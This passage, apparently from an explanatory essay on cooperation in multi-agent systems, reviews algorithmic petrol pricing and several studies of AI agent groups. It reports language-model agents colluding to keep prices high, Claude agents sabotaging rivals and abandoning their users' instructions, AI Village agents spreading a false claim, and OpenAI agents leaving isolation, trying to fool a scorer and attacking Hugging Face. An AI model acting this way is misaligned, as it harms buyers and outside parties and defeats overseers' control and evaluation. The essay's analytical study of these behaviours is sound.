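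Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of this race on ordinary days. High-frequency traders made 34% of the purchases at the lowest price on offer, but 58% of the last hundred purchases before that price rose, which suggests they were buying before slower sellers could update their offers. Their trading pattern didn't change significantly while prices fell on 6 May, so the race alone can't explain why that day was different.

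### Pricing software at petrol stations

The firms racing for speed would gain by cooperating. Sellers who compete on price are also in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if their software leads them to cooperate, their customers pay more.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that suggested a station had adopted it. Most of these changes came around 2017. Stations may adopt software for reasons that affect their margins directly, so they used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station.

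Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. These comparisons are the study's most useful evidence because, if the software had merely cut costs or predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at adopting stations that had no rival or whose rival hadn't adopted it.

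The pattern suggests weaker competition but doesn't show how the software weakened it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2023 article also called by that name and written by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, discusses whether stations might coordinate through a shared software supplier. Headquarters might also have changed their pricing strategy when they bought the software. To rule this out, researchers would need to assign the software to stations at random, or at least read its code.

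Another possibility is that fast software makes undercutting pointless. Suppose two stations pay 10 for a unit of fuel, and each charges 13 or 14. Each day, a hundred drivers want one unit each, but ten of them won't pay more than 13.50. Drivers buy from the cheaper station, or divide evenly if the prices match. Each station earns 180 a day if both charge 14, and 150 if both charge 13. If only one charges 13, it earns 300 and the other earns nothing.

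Starting from a price of 14, a station that undercuts its rival gains 120 a day until the rival responds, after which both earn 30 a day less. If the rival takes a day to respond, four days of lower profits cancel the gain. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is only 5, and four hours cancel it. Fast repricing can therefore support high prices without an agreement between the stations.

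Learning agents don't always find such strategies. The honest firms in Kolumbus and Nisan's example would each have earned 1⁄32 instead of 1⁄36 if their agents had jointly restricted output.

### Language models that set prices

Language models have colluded more readily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

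Even with every direct communication channel removed, the agents used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same. A matched price that stays well above cost is stronger evidence. Anthropic judged that the agents were still colluding. The test would be more informative about real markets if it also paired models from different companies, because copies of one model may settle on the same price by reasoning alike.

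In the petrol example, the result of both stations raising their price from 13 to 14 depends on who belongs to the group:

| Group | Change in total welfare per day |
|---|---|
| The two stations | +60 |
| The hundred drivers | −95 |
| Everyone | −35 |

These figures treat a unit of money as equally valuable to everyone. The overall loss comes from the ten drivers who stop buying. If they had kept buying at 14, the stations would have gained what the drivers lost, and the utilitarian score would not have changed. Anyone who would still object to the higher price must be using a different welfare function or believe that a unit of money matters more to drivers than to station owners.

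Tewolde and colleagues' warning about collusion applies here, since repeated interaction, public records and private messages can all help sellers keep prices high. Making the sellers' agents serve their owners more faithfully won't protect buyers, because those owners profit from the high prices.

### Conflicts between Claude agents

Most of Anthropic's other findings also come from designed tests, though one test reproduces a problem the company had seen in real use. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each of several Claude models. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work.

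The users' goals did conflict, because only one version could replace the original. But the fighting made things worse for everyone by threatening to leave the program unusable, as in a game of Chicken where nobody swerves. The agents were also wrong about each other's motives. Rerunning the test with agents that knew about all three orders from the start would show how much of the fighting came from that mistake.

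Runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of these truces came from the performance contests mentioned earlier, in which the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. That is probably better than endless sabotage, but those users had not agreed to the contest. An agent that makes peace on its own authority may be helping the group while harming its principal's interests.

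In another test, agents that shared a limited job queue wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. This would be a social dilemma if agents that made fewer requests finished fewer jobs. But the copies of the model may also have all had the same bad idea at once. Agents can make the same choice, as when Anthropic started 30 of them together on a software project and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code.

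Other failures happened without any conflict. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts known to all four favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents all wanted the best option, so the groups' lower accuracy came from how they shared and weighed information.

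Groups can also do well. In a search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, whereas agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, they found a similar number of flaws per token.

### The AI Village

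The AI Village is a long-running public project in which agents from several companies work together using their own computers and a group chat. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day. The agents usually work toward a shared goal, such as raising money for charity, for one to three weeks.

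The agents repeatedly summarise their notes to save space, and can lose doubts and corrections in the process. During a project to reduce poverty, they offered charities a tool for checking who was eligible for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful, and later told other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

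The agents had no conflict of interest here. They passed on a false record and harmed the outsiders they misled. An agent working alone also has to summarise its notes, so it might have made the same mistake. The Village has no single agent working on the same goals for comparison, and Kozobarich's examples don't show how common such errors are.

One activity gave the agents opposing goals. While building a game, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code. The others could vote to remove a suspected saboteur. They removed GPT-5 after a DeepSeek model mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a hidden message. The conflict made the agents suspicious, but they made the wrong decision because they accepted bad evidence.

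### Agents that gave up their own tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board and looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find information about the scorer.

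Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would tell the others something useful. METR, which evaluates AI systems, noticed none of the free-riding expected in a public goods game. However, many of the agents believed they had already failed, because they had seen an answer obtained by a shortcut and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it.

This belief changes how much an agent expects to lose by volunteering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment would help other agents pass five more tasks in total. An agent with a 60% chance of passing its own task gives up 0.6 of an expected pass, so it would volunteer only if it weighted the others' results at least 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12 times as much as its own. With a 2% chance, the threshold is 0.004, so almost any concern for the others is enough. One agent that agreed to end its run early reasoned,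 "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another set up an experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

The agents were probably wrong about how much they gave up by not submitting the answer. METR believes the scorer didn't check how they had found it, so they could have passed by submitting it. Many thus gave up a near-certain pass while believing they were giving up very little.

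The agents may also have been following orders. Some agents recruited others for these experiments and pressured those who hesitated. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that models may have learned to give in to persuasion, absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or received rewards for group success.

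METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and found evidence of mixed motives. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 mentioned reciprocity or helping peers. Some agents could be counted under several motives. AI agents classified the motives, with little human checking. A better test of altruism would offer the same experiment to agents that still expected to pass, and vary whether the request came from a coordinator.

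The agents also made their own rules for sharing files and infrastructure. They named owners, asked each other to hold off, and allowed vetoes. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent announced a countdown and replaced the file after nobody objected. A different agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

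Judged by their shared aim of passing the test, the agents cooperated impressively, even though they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied. But OpenAI hadn't authorised what they did, and it harmed Hugging Face. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the agents had high collective alignment but low individual alignment. Less cooperation among them would have been better for almost everyone else.

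### Comparison with the experiments

The petrol stations' behavior fits the theory of repeated games, and the information failures in Anthropic's tests and the AI Village resemble those in the clinic experiments. The behavior of the agents that METR studied is harder to reconcile with earlier results. In Paliskara and colleagues' teams of sixteen Sonnet 5 agents, only 10% acted on the shared token budget. On OpenAI's message board, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

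Selection explains part of the difference. METR counted only agents that had already found and used the board, while Paliskara and colleagues counted every agent in the team. The agents on the board could also see what their peers were doing and often received specific assignments, which may have prevented the waiting that hurt the larger token-budget teams.

Selection doesn't explain why OpenAI's o3, in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, withheld help it could have given at no loss to itself, even when explicitly instructed to help. Most of the agents on the board were copies of a research model from the same company, and nobody had told them to help each other. They differed from o3 in their training, their tasks and what they thought they had to lose, so we can't tell from the two results which of these differences mattered.

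Anthropic's tests also had mixed results. When agents could talk to each other, they quickly agreed to keep prices high. But in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could also talk, they all defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.
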